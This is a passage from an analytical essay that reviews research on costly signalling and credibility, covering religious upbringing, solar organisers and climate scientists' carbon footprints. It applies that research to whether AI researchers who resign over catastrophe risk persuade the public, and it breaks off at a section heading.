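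The catastrophe claim provokes emotion. In an experiment Henrich describes, children in Los Angeles and the Ecuadorian Amazon remembered which unfamiliar animals were dangerous better than the animals' names or diets. But people can remember an idea without believing it. Henrich calls this the Mickey Mouse problem, because millions of people know about Mickey Mouse but nobody organises their life around him. Fear might likewise make the catastrophe claim widely known, while its strangeness keeps people from accepting it.

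A small change to the equation shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the belief's own appeal, with a negative value if people find it repugnant or absurd, and add it to the second bracket. The belief then spreads when

q > (δ − a)/[ψ(1 − c) + δ]

With Henrich's other values, an appeal of +0.03 lowers the threshold from 38.5% to 15%, and an appeal of −0.03 raises it to 62%. The belief spreads even if nobody acts on it when its appeal is above +0.05, and it declines even if everybody acts on it when its appeal is below −0.08. Costly acts therefore matter most for beliefs that people find neither very attractive nor very repellent.

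The assumption of random meetings is also unrealistic. The news covers a lopsided sample of AI researchers, so outsiders hear about far more costly acts than they would through chance meetings, which should help the belief spread. But outsiders spend most of their time with people who do nothing about AI. Henrich's model can't show which influence is stronger, because it gives every meeting the same weight.

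### Costly groups in a larger population

In Henrich's model, either everyone or no one ends up holding the belief, but real populations contain lasting minorities. Wildman and Sosis (2011) extended the model to allow for this in *Stability of Groups with Costly Beliefs and Practices* (Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation). They simulated 300 people who could join or leave costly groups, starting with 20 groups, each with a charismatic leader. People outside the groups met a group member or leader in only about 5% of their encounters. Meeting someone whose behaviour matched their beliefs made a person more likely to adopt that way of life, and meeting a hypocrite had the opposite effect.

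Wildman and Sosis ran the simulation 100 times, for 5,000 rounds each. Costly groups persisted under all the settings they tried, with average total memberships of between 92 and 265 of the 300 people. A costly belief therefore doesn't have to win over a whole population to survive. (Their summary of Henrich's model says that it has two stable outcomes when *b* is less than *c*. His equations require the opposite, but the slip doesn't affect their simulation, which leaves *b* out.)

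In every run, surviving groups had leaders who acted on their stated beliefs more consistently than the leaders of groups that died out, and the difference was statistically significant in 87% of runs. Charisma mattered much less, with a significant difference in only 8%. These results support Henrich less than they seem to, because Wildman and Sosis built the importance of consistency into the simulation's rules. They also didn't test the simulation against data from any real population.

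Wildman and Sosis tried a few runs in which people also met online, and assumed that scepticism towards members of other groups was twice as strong there. The groups were just as stable, but Wildman and Sosis didn't examine whether online meetings recruited people differently from meetings in person. That would be useful to know for AI risk, since few outsiders will ever meet a researcher who has resigned.

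The simulation is also a poor guide to persuading outsiders, because people in it can adopt the costly belief only by joining a group. It doesn't model someone who reads about a resignation, becomes worried, and writes one letter to a legislator. Groups in the simulation can also last for thousands of rounds while many people remain outside, so a community whose members make large sacrifices over AI risk could be very stable without convincing most people around it.

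## Evidence from religion

Henrich's equations, and the simulation Wildman and Sosis built on them, assume that people become more likely to adopt a belief when they see others act on it. Most attempts to test this assumption concern religion, where the claims are hard to check and the acts, such as fasting or giving money away, are easy to see. Researchers usually ask adults how devoutly their parents behaved and compare the answers with what the adults now believe.

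### Parents who practised what they preached

Lanman and Buhrmester devised the questionnaire used in much of this research. In *Religious actions speak louder than words* (2017), they reported two online surveys of Americans, the first with 216 participants. Five questions measured how far participants' parents or other caregivers had acted on their religion, for example by doing charity work for it. People who remembered more of these acts were more likely to believe in a god and more religious in general, even after the analysis adjusted for how religious their upbringing had been overall. Answers to these questions also predicted belief better than explicit religious teaching did.

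The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 46% had no religion, about twice the national share. Lanman told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the claim is only probabilistic. Some people see many displays and reject theism, and others see very few and embrace it.

Later researchers found better samples. *Testing theories of secularization and religious belief in the Czech Republic and Slovakia* (Willard and Cingl, 2017) compared two countries that shared a state for most of the twentieth century and have similar languages and institutions. Yet most Slovaks are religious, while the Czech Republic is one of the least religious countries in the world. A market research firm surveyed 2,022 people, about half in each country, in samples that matched the population on age, gender, income and region.

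Slovaks believed in God more strongly than Czechs (*d* = 0.85, where *d* is the difference between group averages in standard deviations). They also remembered more credibility-enhancing displays by their parents (*d* = 0.89) and more churchgoing at age 12 (*d* = 1.03). When Willard and Cingl controlled for these two measures, the gap between the countries shrank by 70% for belief in God and by 80% for religious practice.

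The two measures accounted for about 18% of the variation in belief in God, beyond what demographics explained. Differences in how people think, such as a tendency to regard the mind as separate from the body, accounted for 8%, and insecurity about crime, money and public services for less than 1%. Seeing such displays in childhood was almost unrelated to paranormal beliefs, which suggests that the displays don't simply make children more credulous.

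However, just over a third of the reduction in the gap came from parents' displays, and the rest came from churchgoing. A child in church sees adults act on their beliefs, but also hears sermons, makes friends and gets used to a routine.

Gervais, Najle and Caluori (2021), in *The Origins of Religious Disbelief*, asked the same questions about caregivers in a nationally representative survey of 1,417 American adults, and preregistered their analyses. They compared four possible sources of disbelief. Seeing few displays in childhood was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.28, compared with 0.13 for a reflective style of thinking and 0.05 for being worse at imagining other people's perspectives. The fourth, a sense of security in life, had almost no correlation with disbelief. Reflective thinking predicted disbelief only among people who had seen relatively few displays.

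Displays were the best of four predictors, but their simple correlation with belief was only 0.38, so the two shared about 14% of their variation. Social conservatism correlated more strongly with belief, at 0.48, although religion may be a cause of conservatism as well as an effect.

Joseph Langston and colleagues studied when people stop believing. Dolan (2018), reporting on the study for PsyPost, wrote that people tend to become atheists at a younger age if their religious parents did not act on what they said.

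### Other reasons to resemble one's parents

All these results come from adults describing their childhoods, so they are open to several explanations that have nothing to do with credibility.

Other influences in the household might explain why parents who make sacrifices for their religion have religious children. These parents probably also pray at meals, choose religious schools, and make it unpleasant for a teenager to stop believing. Lanman and Buhrmester adjust for overall upbringing, which accounts for some of this, but a few survey questions can measure an upbringing only roughly. Temperament might also explain the link. If a liking for ritual and authority runs in families, devout parents would tend to have devout children even if the children learned nothing from watching them.

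Memory may also distort the results. The questionnaire covers whether caregivers were good religious role models, which is more a judgment than a memory. Someone who left the church after a quarrel with their father may now remember him as a hypocrite, while a sister who stayed remembers him as devout. In that case, the adult's belief would affect the memory instead of the other way round.

Researchers could separate these explanations by recording what parents do while their children are young and interviewing the children decades later, or by studying adopted children. None of the surveys used either method. They also didn't measure whether participants had thought their parents were sincere, so a child who copied a habit without thinking about anyone's beliefs would look the same in the data as one who reasoned as Henrich describes.

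### What a shaman's taboos tell his neighbours

In *Why do religious leaders observe costly prohibitions?*, Singh and Henrich (2020) studied the Mentawai, a people of Indonesia whose shamans observe special taboos. Such self-denial is common. Shamans and similar practitioners gave up food, sex or social contact in 83% of the societies in a representative sample that Winkelman and White coded in 1987.

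Singh and Henrich asked Mentawai participants to compare two people in short scenarios. The questions included which of the two believed more in Arat Sabulungan, the traditional Mentawai religion, and which would eat sour food during a ceremony, a taboo act that the Mentawai expect to bring misfortune. Participants judged a shaman who kept the special taboos to be a stronger believer, more cooperative, less like an ordinary human, and more supernaturally powerful.

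This supports the first step in Henrich's theory, in which observers infer what a speaker believes from a costly act. It doesn't show that observers then adopt the belief, because participants judged the shaman's faith rather than reporting any change in their own. Participants also drew other inferences about the shaman, so if his self-denial does make people more religious, they may be responding to his apparent powers more than to his sincerity.

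The participants also knew the taboos and what it meant to break them. Visitors who didn't know the taboos might see a man refuse fruit and conclude that he wasn't hungry. Researchers have run into this problem with the questions about parents. *Cluster*, which documents the measures in a later international survey, has one version of the questions for historically Christian countries and separate versions for Japan and China.

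### Keeping believers and making converts

The surveys mostly show which children of religious parents stay religious. An outsider deciding what to think about AI is more like someone from a non-religious home who might convert, and there is much less evidence about converts.

Willard and Cingl examined the two groups separately. Among about 900 people from religious homes, each additional point on the seven-point scale of parental displays was associated with 24% higher odds of still being religious. If the relationship is causal, someone with an even chance of remaining religious would have about a 61% chance if their parents had scored two points higher.

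Among people from non-religious homes, parental displays predicted nothing. But only 65 of them had become religious, and their parents averaged 0.86 on a scale of displays from 0 to 6, so the children saw very few. The study therefore did little to test whether displays convert people.

Going to church at age 12 predicted conversion. Each step up the attendance scale was associated with about twice the odds of converting, but this estimate is imprecise because there were so few converts. Willard and Cingl suggest that relatives or other members of the community took these children to church. If so, even the converts from non-religious homes often had a believer close to them.

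Atran and Henrich (2010), in *The Evolution of Religion*, write that rituals with costly displays deepen people's commitment to gods and religious communities, which is an effect on people who already have some commitment. Irish research, much of it about clerical abuse, also found that greater exposure to displays was associated with more orthodox beliefs among practising Catholics, but the association was inconsistent and sometimes reversed among those who had drifted away or left.

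Insiders and outsiders may respond differently to an act even if they interpret it the same way. The resignation in the earlier worked example raised an outsider's probability for the catastrophe claim from 5% to 8.3%. The same evidence would raise a colleague's probability from 40% to 54%, and the colleague might then start looking for another job. The colleague would also know better what the shares were worth, which would widen the difference.

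This reasoning would roughly predict that a resignation leads several colleagues to resign but leaves the public unmoved. Estimating the effect on the public from the effect on colleagues would therefore be a mistake.

### Trust across religious lines

Hall and colleagues (2015) came closer to testing how a stranger's act affects an outsider. In *Costly Signaling Increases Trust, Even Across Religious Affiliations*, Christian participants rated how much they trusted Muslims and other Christians. In the first two experiments, some of the people they rated gave to religious charities, and in the third, some followed religious dietary rules. Participants trusted Muslims and Christians who made these sacrifices more than those who did not. A fourth experiment also linked costly acts to trust in members of both religions.

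These are experiments, so shared households and distorted memories can't explain the results. They also show that people can respond well to a sacrifice for a religion they don't share, which gives some reason to hope that outsiders will respect a researcher who resigns.

But the Christians trusted the person, and Hall and colleagues did not report that they found Islam any more plausible. There is little reason to expect that they would. A Christian could believe that a Muslim who keeps to a strict diet is honest and disciplined, but also that someone from a Muslim family would probably be just as sincere if Islam were false. The diet would then be good evidence of sincerity but almost no evidence about whether Islam is true.

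Even the increase in trust may depend on the act. Hellyer and colleagues (2026) found that religious headscarves and beards often made people seem less trustworthy, even to highly religious respondents. They argue that such markers bring to mind much more than religiosity, and that the associations differ for men and women. A headscarf differs from a gift to charity in many ways, including how clearly it benefits someone else. Still, an observer who recognises an act as typical of a group may respond to the group more than to the sacrifice. If resigning from an AI company comes to seem typical of people with a particular political outlook, outsiders may judge the next resignation by what they think of those people.

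Findings on religion may also not apply to secular life. *Costs do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* compared 11 groups, including four American college fraternities. The fraternities demanded more of their members than social clubs did, but their members trusted one another no more, and trust was no higher in the more demanding fraternities. The suggested explanation is that secular groups lack repeated rituals with a supernatural meaning. Eleven groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and trust between members is different from an outsider's trust in a stranger. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that giving something up builds trust equally well in every setting.

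### Martyrs and their audiences

Martyrdom looks like the best example of a sacrifice that persuades outsiders, and the trials of early Christians closely fit Henrich's account of it. A Roman official might release a defendant who offered incense to the emperor's image, so a doubter would have found a refusal very hard to explain.

Henrich's evidence for the effect on observers is historical and mostly comes from the sociologist Rodney Stark. Stark calculated that growth of about 40% a decade would have been enough to turn Christianity from a tiny sect into a religion of several million people by the year 300. He thought martyrs helped by showing how much their faith was worth to them, but he also argued that people usually converted through friends and relatives who were already Christian. On his account, a martyr's death could have strengthened the resolve of other Christians, who then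 kept persuading their neighbours, even if it converted few of the strangers who watched it.

Nobody counted how many spectators at martyrdoms converted, and no similar religion without martyrs exists for comparison. The choice of cases is also biased, because religions that survived persecution kept records of their martyrs and celebrated them. In seventeenth-century Japan, the authorities executed large numbers of Christians, many of them in public, and Christianity shrank to small hidden communities. This shows that martyrdom doesn't guarantee growth, though the deaths may still have impressed people who didn't convert because the same persecution made it very dangerous.

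Czechoslovakia allows a closer comparison, though it concerns persecution in general rather than martyrdom. According to Willard and Cingl, the communist government suppressed religion among both Czechs and Slovaks. In Slovakia, the Catholic Church became a symbol of opposition and religious belief survived. Among Czechs, the share belonging to a religious group fell from 93.9% in 1950 to 43.7% in 1991. Willard and Cingl think this may be partly because Czechs had long distrusted the Church's political power. If so, what believers endured under the same government had more influence on people who already sympathised with them.

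### A stranger in the news

A child who goes to church with a parent every week from age five to fifteen sees that parent act on a belief about 500 times, and can compare this with how the parent behaves on other days. Someone who reads about Coxon's resignation learns of one act by a stranger, through a journalist's account. None of the upbringing surveys tested the effect of reading about a stranger's act. Lanman and Buhrmester asked only about caregivers, and wrote that displays by peers and admired religious figures still needed study.

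The Mentawai results suggest that a reader who understands what Coxon gave up will probably think he is sincere, and Hall and colleagues' experiments suggest that the reader may also trust him more as a person. The research on religion gives little reason to expect that the reader will therefore adopt the catastrophe claim. The effect on belief should be larger for people who already half believe the claim, including some of his former colleagues.

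It may also be larger for people who know someone like him. A man whose sister works on AI safety may have watched her turn down better-paid jobs for years and worry about AI risk when she had nothing to gain by it. Although he is outside the field, his position is much closer to that of the child in church, and he can ask her why if she resigns.

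## Evidence from solar, climate and open-science advocates

Experiments on environmental advocates come much closer than the surveys on religion to showing how people respond to a single act by a stranger. Participants read about someone who urges people to install solar panels or use less energy, and who either follows this advice or ignores it. Each participant gets one version at random, so upbringing and temperament can't explain a difference between the groups. Another study examined a real campaign, in which residents had to decide whether to buy something expensive.

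### Solar panels in Connecticut

From 2012 to 2015, a programme called Solarize CT encouraged homeowners in Connecticut to install solar panels, offering a group price for a limited time. In each town, a volunteer organiser held events and urged residents to sign up. Only 0.4% of American households had panels in 2014, according to Walsh, and there was little social pressure to install them. This made the programme useful to Kraft-Todd and colleagues, who wanted to know how advocates can spread a practice that has no social pressure behind it.

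Across 58 towns with 1.4 million residents, organisers who installed solar panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more residents than those who didn't. Most organisers were local officials or members of clean-energy committees. The programme had recruited them because they were well connected, whether or not they wanted panels themselves, and only about a third installed them through it.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. An accepted draft of the paper, covering 56 towns, gives 38% instead of 62.8%. Only about 20 organisers installed panels, so a few unusually successful towns could change the average a lot. In the draft, towns whose organiser installed panels had about 19 more installations than other towns, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 34.

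The percentage increase also represents few people. The average town had roughly 25,000 residents, so 19 extra installations is fewer than one per thousand residents. An organiser could achieve that increase by winning over a few households that were already tempted, without changing what anyone else in town thought of solar power.

### The organiser's roof

Organisers who installed panels may have differed from those who didn't in ways unrelated to credibility. They may have been keener and worked harder. Some towns may have had better installation companies, which would have attracted both organisers and residents. An organiser may also have signed up because the campaign was already going well.

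To deal with this problem, Kraft-Todd and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether organisers install panels but has no other connection to what residents do. They used the suitability of the organiser's own roof. An organiser whose roof gets too little sun can't install panels, however keen they are, and a sunny roof doesn't make anyone campaign harder. Comparing towns by the suitability of the organiser's roof, instead of the organiser's decision, should therefore remove the effect of enthusiasm.

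In the draft, organisers with suitable roofs were 60 percentage points more likely to install panels. The reported estimates imply that their towns had about 16 more installations than towns whose organisers had unsuitable roofs. If a suitable roof affects a town's installations only by letting the organiser install, all 16 must come from the 60% of organisers whose decision depended on the roof. Dividing 16 by 0.60 gives about 27 additional installations for each organiser who installed. The confidence interval runs from 10 to 45, so the effect is unlikely to be zero but could be much smaller or larger than 27.

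This reasoning would fail if organisers with shaded roofs tended to live in shaded towns, where few residents could install panels either. Kraft-Todd and colleagues found that their main comparison held up when they controlled for the number of suitable homes in each town, which makes this less of a worry.

A harder problem is that organisers who have installed panels also know more about solar. They can explain the paperwork, show neighbours the panels, and quote their own electricity bills. Comparing organisers with and without panels can't separate this knowledge from credibility, because both come from installing them. The field study is good evidence that installing panels made organisers more persuasive, but it doesn't show why.

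### Overhearing what the organiser thinks

Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested the explanation in three preregistered online experiments with 1,805 participants. The detailed figures here come from the draft.

In the first experiment, 200 people read about the campaign and an appeal from an organiser. Some learned that he had installed panels through the programme, and the others learned that he had chosen not to. Participants then rated how likely they would be to install panels themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 when the organiser had installed panels and 3.97 when he hadn't (*d* = 0.75).

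Participants also answered 12 questions about how beneficial the organiser thought the programme was. Their answers statistically accounted for 97% of the effect, but this kind of analysis is weak evidence about causes. People who came to like solar panels for some other reason may have assumed that the organiser liked them too.

The second experiment therefore changed the second-order belief directly. Its 399 participants read that they had overheard the organiser speaking in confidence. In some versions he said that solar panels were beneficial, and in others that they weren't. Separately, he had either installed panels or chosen not to.

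If installing panels persuades people because it reveals what the organiser believes, it should matter much less once they already know his opinion. In the experiment, the organiser's private opinion made a very large difference, with average ratings of 5.20 when he favoured panels and 2.40 when he didn't (*d* = 1.86). Whether he had installed them made a small difference, with averages of 4.00 if he had and 3.60 if he hadn't (*d* = 0.25). The effect of installing was a third of its size in the first experiment. Kraft-Todd and colleagues estimate that second-order beliefs explain 59% of the original effect.

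For some participants, what the organiser did conflicted with what he thought. They were much more willing to install panels when he had none but privately praised them (4.89) than when he had them but privately doubted their value (2.46). The result should have been the reverse if people mainly reject advice from hypocrites or mainly copy what seems normal.

Overhearing a private remark is much like using the perfect lie detector in the earlier worked example. There, proof of sincerity raised the probability of the catastrophe claim from 5% to only 9.5%, and proof of insincerity would have lowered it to 2.9%. The solar participants seem to have changed their beliefs much more. One likely reason is that a solar organiser has seen the prices and talked to customers, and so is well placed to know whether panels are worth buying. An AI researcher's honest opinion about superintelligence may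 be much less reliable.

The result also suggests that a resignation would add little for outsiders who had already seen convincing evidence of what AI researchers say in private, such as leaked messages.

In the third experiment, 1,206 people read about an organiser promoting one of four practices that were even less accepted than solar panels: wearing a face mask when ill, replacing a lawn with more sustainable ground cover, buying carbon offsets for flights, and buying only used goods. (The paper appeared in 2018, before the pandemic made masks common.) Participants were more willing to adopt the practice if the organiser had adopted it, with a pooled effect of *d* = 0.33 (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.44). The effect didn't differ reliably between the four practices.

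This is less than half the effect for solar panels. Perhaps wearing a mask or buying an offset is too easy for a non-believer to be good evidence of belief, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that. Rand, one of the researchers, told Walsh that they had unpublished data showing the same effect for many other behaviours. It is hard to know how much weight to give these data, because other people can't examine them.

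### Climate researchers' carbon footprints

In *No One's Perfect*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Shahzeen Attari describes giving a seminar on how people perceive energy use. Afterward, a man in the audience asked why he should listen to her when she had flown there. At the time, she thought her travel was irrelevant to her findings. She later ran experiments with David Krantz and Elke Weber to test whether audiences agree.

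Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016) summarises the first of these studies. About 3,000 Americans read a story in which a leading climate researcher gives a talk advising people to fly less and use less energy at home. The story then describes the researcher's own habits. Participants rated the researcher's credibility on six questions, and Attari and her colleagues combined the ratings into a score from −1 to +1. When an audience question revealed the researcher's home energy use, the average score was +0.55 for low use and 0.00 for high use.

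Participants cared less about flying, although Attari notes that it contributes far more to a researcher's footprint. They may have regarded it as part of the job. That would fit Henrich's theory, because a researcher who fully believed the talk might still fly across the country to give it, while a large, wasteful house is harder to excuse. Buying carbon offsets only partly repaired the researcher's standing.

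The follow-up is more relevant to AI because it measured support for government policy. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) gave 3,646 Americans a similar story in which the researcher also recommended one of six policies. The policies were regulating carbon dioxide, taxing it, building nuclear power plants, stabilising the population, investing in renewable energy, and improving public transport. The researcher had either a modest, efficient home or a large one with a high energy bill.

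Credibility again depended heavily on the home, averaging +0.51 for the efficient one and +0.07 for the wasteful one. But one of the six credibility questions asked whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice. A participant who strongly agreed rather than strongly disagreed would score 0.33 higher, even with the same answers to the other five questions. In principle, then, most of the 0.44 difference could mean only that participants had understood the story.

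Policy support does not have this problem, and it changed much less. On a five-point scale, support was about 0.2 points higher when the researcher had the efficient home, as if one participant in five had moved up one step, for example from neutral to mild support. For renewable energy, which most participants favoured anyway, the difference was only 0.07 points and could easily have been due to chance.

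Attari and colleagues describe the effect on policy support as substantial, citing the strong association between credibility and support. Among participants who gave the researcher very low credibility scores, 26 out of 34 opposed the carbon tax he recommended. Among those who gave him very high scores, 69 out of 81 supported it. These figures probably exaggerate the influence of credibility, because people who dislike carbon taxes are likely to think less of anyone who recommends one, and participants stated their view of the policy before they rated the researcher. The difference of 0.2 points is a better guide, because the researcher's home was assigned at random.

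In another experiment, Attari and colleagues tested whether researchers with a large carbon footprint can regain credibility by reducing it. They told 1,772 people about a researcher who had flown a lot or wasted energy at home, and who had since changed this behavior completely, partly or not at all. Participants found researchers who had reformed, even partly, about as credible as those in the earlier study who had always had a low footprint.

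This is encouraging for someone who resigned over the danger after years of building AI systems, because outsiders may judge them by what they do now. However, outsiders may find a senior AI researcher's past work harder to overlook than a climate researcher's past flights. The flights are a tiny share of the world's emissions, while the AI researcher may have made a lasting contribution to the technology they now warn about.

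### Stricter habits, no more persuasion

If cutting one's emissions makes advice more convincing, cutting them further might help more. But people sometimes resent those who behave better than they do, particularly if they feel judged. Psychologists call this do-gooder derogation. Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, tested whether it affects environmental advocates.

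They recruited 2,362 Americans and analysed responses from 2,204, excluding those who were probably taking the survey from abroad. Participants read about Katherine Branner, who recommends a renewable electricity plan that costs about 10% more than the standard one. She was either a leading scientist giving a public talk or a neighbour the participant met on the way home.

Branner also described how she lived. In the strictest version, her home was among the most efficient 1%, she ate no meat or cheese, and she never flew. In the moderate version, her home was about average, and she had cut down on meat and avoided flying when she could. In the wasteful version, her home was among the least efficient 5%, she ate a lot of meat, and she had made no effort to fly less.

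| Branner's role and habits | Her credibility (−1 to +1) | Participants' interest in the plan (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist, wasteful | 0.18 | 2.57 |
| Scientist, moderate | 0.56 | 3.08 |
| Scientist, strict | 0.57 | 2.97 |
| Neighbour, wasteful | 0.31 | 2.87 |
| Neighbour, moderate | 0.59 | 3.05 |
| Neighbour, strict | 0.56 | 2.95 |

Ignoring her own advice harmed Branner much more as a scientist than as a neighbour. Sparkman and Attari suggest that people hold experts to a higher standard. Birnbaum and Stegner similarly found that the bias of someone examining a used car mattered more when that person was an expert. If people who hear warnings about AI react the same way, senior researchers have more to lose than ordinary campaigners by appearing not to act on their own warnings.

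The evidence that strict habits put people off is weak. Across both roles, scientist and neighbour, interest in the plan averaged 2.96 for the strict Branner and 3.06 for the moderate one. If strictness had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time (*p* = 0.09). The strict Branner was also rated no less credible. Sparkman and Attari expected people to resent a strict neighbour more than a strict scientist, because we compare ourselves more with people like us, but they didn't find this.

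It is clearer that strict habits didn't help. This may be because both the strict and the moderate Branner had signed up for the renewable plan, while the wasteful one had only thought about it. Signing up is the act that best fits the advice, so someone who has done it may already seem sincere, and giving up cheese as well would add little.

A researcher who has given up a large block of shares may therefore gain little by also giving away their savings. Resignations seem less likely than Branner's case to provoke resentment. A meat eater may feel judged by a vegetarian, but few outsiders have had to decide whether to leave an AI company. Large donations might provoke more resentment, because anyone with money can feel that they ought to give some of it.

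### Scientists, politicians and insurers

Kraft-Todd and Rand (2021) applied the theory to the spread of open science among scientists in *Practice what you preach*. Open science includes sharing data and publishing an analysis plan before seeing the results. These practices suit the theory well because they take time and can expose a researcher's mistakes, so someone who thought them pointless would have little reason to adopt them. But the audience is other scientists, who can adopt the same practices and understand the time and risk involved. In that respect, the closest equivalent in AI is a researcher trying to influence colleagues, who also have jobs they could leave.

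Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025), in *Climate Hypocrisy Attacks Are Bipartisan, but Their Impact Is Unequal*, examined failures to act in two preregistered studies with 962 Americans in total. In the first, participants judged people who did four environmentally harmful things, such as driving to work every day. On a scale from 1 ("absolutely wrong") to 7 ("absolutely right"), the average rating across all four was 2.53 if the person had urged others to do the opposite and 4.44 if they had not. The difference was largest among participants who gave little support to climate policies.

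The second study used invented social media posts about politicians who, for example, promoted fossil fuels. Participants again disapproved more if the politician had also preached green principles. They then divided an imaginary $100 among an environmental charity, a group that disputes the case for climate action, and an unrelated charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out one participant's choice with real money. Reading about hypocrisy made no detectable difference to what they gave.

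Niella and colleagues caution that the charities had no connection with the politicians, so participants had no particular reason to punish the charities for the politicians' faults. Even so, people can evidently disapprove strongly of a speaker without changing what they do about the issue. Sceptics reacted most strongly, which is also awkward for advocates because sceptics are the people they most need to persuade. The 2016 study found large effects on credibility whether or not participants thought climate change was important, but it didn't measure moral disapproval. Why people dislike hypocrites is a separate question, which matters more for researchers who warn about AI and keep building it.

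A more recent project tests costly acts by people who aren't advocates. The *Questionnaire* for a large American experiment sets out 20 messages meant to increase trust in climate scientists. One of them, by Rauchfleisch, MacInnes and Hornsey, explains that insurers use climate projections to set their prices and lose money if the projections are wrong. An insurer that relies on the projections is risking its own money on a belief, and it isn't obviously trying to convert anyone.

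The same approach would be hard to use for AI. If an insurer raised its prices because it expected AI systems to cause accidents, that would be evidence about the risk of accidents. But insurers have no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### From solar panels to AI risk

These experiments answer one of the doubts left by the research on religion by showing that people do respond to a costly act by a stranger they have only read about. The solar experiments suggest that they respond mostly because of what they infer from the act about the stranger's beliefs. How much a resignation would change outsiders' views of AI depends on what the person who resigns is asking for.

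Outsiders can't copy a researcher's resignation the way neighbours can copy a solar installation, and they are less able to check the claims behind it. A solar organiser can tell residents what his panels cost and whether his bills have fallen, and they can get a quote and check his arithmetic. A researcher who resigns asks outsiders to accept a prediction they can't test on a small scale, or to support a policy based on it.

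The policy question in the 2019 climate study is closer to this situation, because participants couldn't impose a carbon tax themselves and supporting one meant relying partly on the researcher's judgment. The effect was also smallest on that question.

| What the advocate did | What participants rated | Effect size *d* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lived fairly sustainably, as a scientist (Sparkman and Attari) | The scientist's credibility | 1.07 |
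| Lived fairly sustainably, as a scientist (Sparkman and Attari) | Their own interest in a renewable electricity plan | 0.50 |
| Installed solar panels (Kraft-Todd and colleagues) | Their own likelihood of installing panels | 0.75 |
| Adopted one of four rarer practices (Kraft-Todd and colleagues) | Their own likelihood of adopting the practice | 0.33 |
| Used little energy at home (Attari and colleagues) | Support for the policy the researcher recommended | About 0.2 |

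The last figure is a rough conversion based on the standard errors in the paper. The studies differ in many ways, so the exact order of the rows means little. But in both climate studies, the act affected people's opinion of the speaker much more than their response to the request. Likewise, if an AI researcher resigned, many outsiders might admire the decision but few might change their minds about regulation.

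Even an effect of 0.2 may be too optimistic, because every comparison in the table is between an advocate who acted and one who conspicuously didn't, and none includes an advocate whose habits were unknown. The difference could therefore come mainly from the harm done by a wasteful home, with little benefit from an efficient one. For AI, the equivalent comparison is between a researcher who resigns and one who gives the same warning but stays at the company. The researcher who resigns could be much more persuasive than the one who stays, but barely more persuasive than a university professor who never worked for an AI company.

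On the other hand, giving up a large block of shares costs far more than insulating a house, and it is much harder to explain for someone who doesn't believe the catastrophe claim. If the climate effects were small because participants doubted that an efficient home proved much, a resignation could have a larger effect. But the strict Branner's greater sacrifices made no difference, which is a reason for caution.

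None of these experiments shows whether a speaker's act makes people more likely to believe a disputed forecast. Attari and colleagues came close by asking participants, after they had read about the researcher, whether they thought climate change was happening. They used the answers to help explain why some people supported the policies more than others. Comparing answers between those who read about the efficient home and those who read about the wasteful one would address the question more directly. But many participants had probably made up their minds about climate change years earlier, so even this comparison would be an imperfect guide to a less familiar claim about AI.

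The participants were also unusual. They all came from Mechanical Turk, and in the 2019 policy study about 40% were liberal or extremely liberal and 14% were conservative or extremely conservative. They answered within minutes of reading the story, and Attari told Indiana University that she didn't know whether the effects would last. That matters for resignations, because someone who reads about one may hear nothing more about it for months.

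A small average change in opinion may be the wrong thing to look for. Attari and colleagues cite research by Levine and Kline (2017) showing that American legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion. The Connecticut organisers succeeded by recruiting a few more households in each town, while most residents did nothing. A resignation that prompted a few hundred people to start campaigning could affect policy more than one that made millions slightly more worried, but its effect might not show up in a survey average.

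## What AI researchers gave up, and what it shows

The solar and climate experiments described one act clearly and left out the rest of the speaker's life. The acts of real AI researchers are harder to interpret because they involve undisclosed shareholdings, mixed motives and new jobs. The table compares the main cases with the conditions for a strong display: a non-believer would lose a lot, other motives are unlikely, the act fits a specific claim, and observers notice it.

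| Who did what | What it cost | Who could see it | Claim it supports | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacob Coxon left Anthropic (September 2026) | Shares two months from vesting, value undisclosed; he kept shares in OpenAI | Millions of people online | AI companies are racing towards systems that could kill everyone | Attention; a welcome from AI safety groups |
| Geoffrey Hinton left Google (May 2023) | The last years of a well-paid career | News audiences worldwide | AI may escape human control | Retirement at 75 |
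| Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI (April 2024) | He risked about $1.7 million in shares but eventually kept them | At first, mostly people who follow AI | OpenAI would not handle very powerful AI responsibly | Anger at his employer; dislike of gagging clauses |
| Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic (February 2026) | A senior safety job; shareholding unknown | News and social media users | The world is in peril, from several causes | A wish to study poetry; disillusionment |
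| David Robinson left OpenAI (by October 2026) | A senior safety job; shareholding unknown | Readers of *The Atlantic* and news reports | AI companies are too careless | Changes to OpenAI's safety teams |
| Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR (August 2026) | Anthropic pay and any unvested shares | Few outsiders at first | Humanity may not survive machines smarter than people | More interesting work |
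| Yoshua Bengio turned to safety research (from 2023) | Time and standing invested in his earlier research | Mostly other researchers | AI could cause a catastrophe | Curiosity; a larger public role |
| Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for a British government institute | Probably some pay | Few outsiders | AI has about a 50% chance of killing everyone | Interest in the research; public service |
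| Anthropic's seven founders pledged 80% of their shares | Nothing yet | News audiences | No specific claim about AI | An older interest in charity; reputation |
| Coxon pledged his OpenAI shares (November 2026) | Nothing yet | People still following his story | AI safety work deserves the money | Public ridicule |
| Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit (2025) | Any personal profit from the stake | Few outsiders | They do not fund AI safety to get richer | Avoiding a conflict of interest |

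### Coxon's two sets of shares

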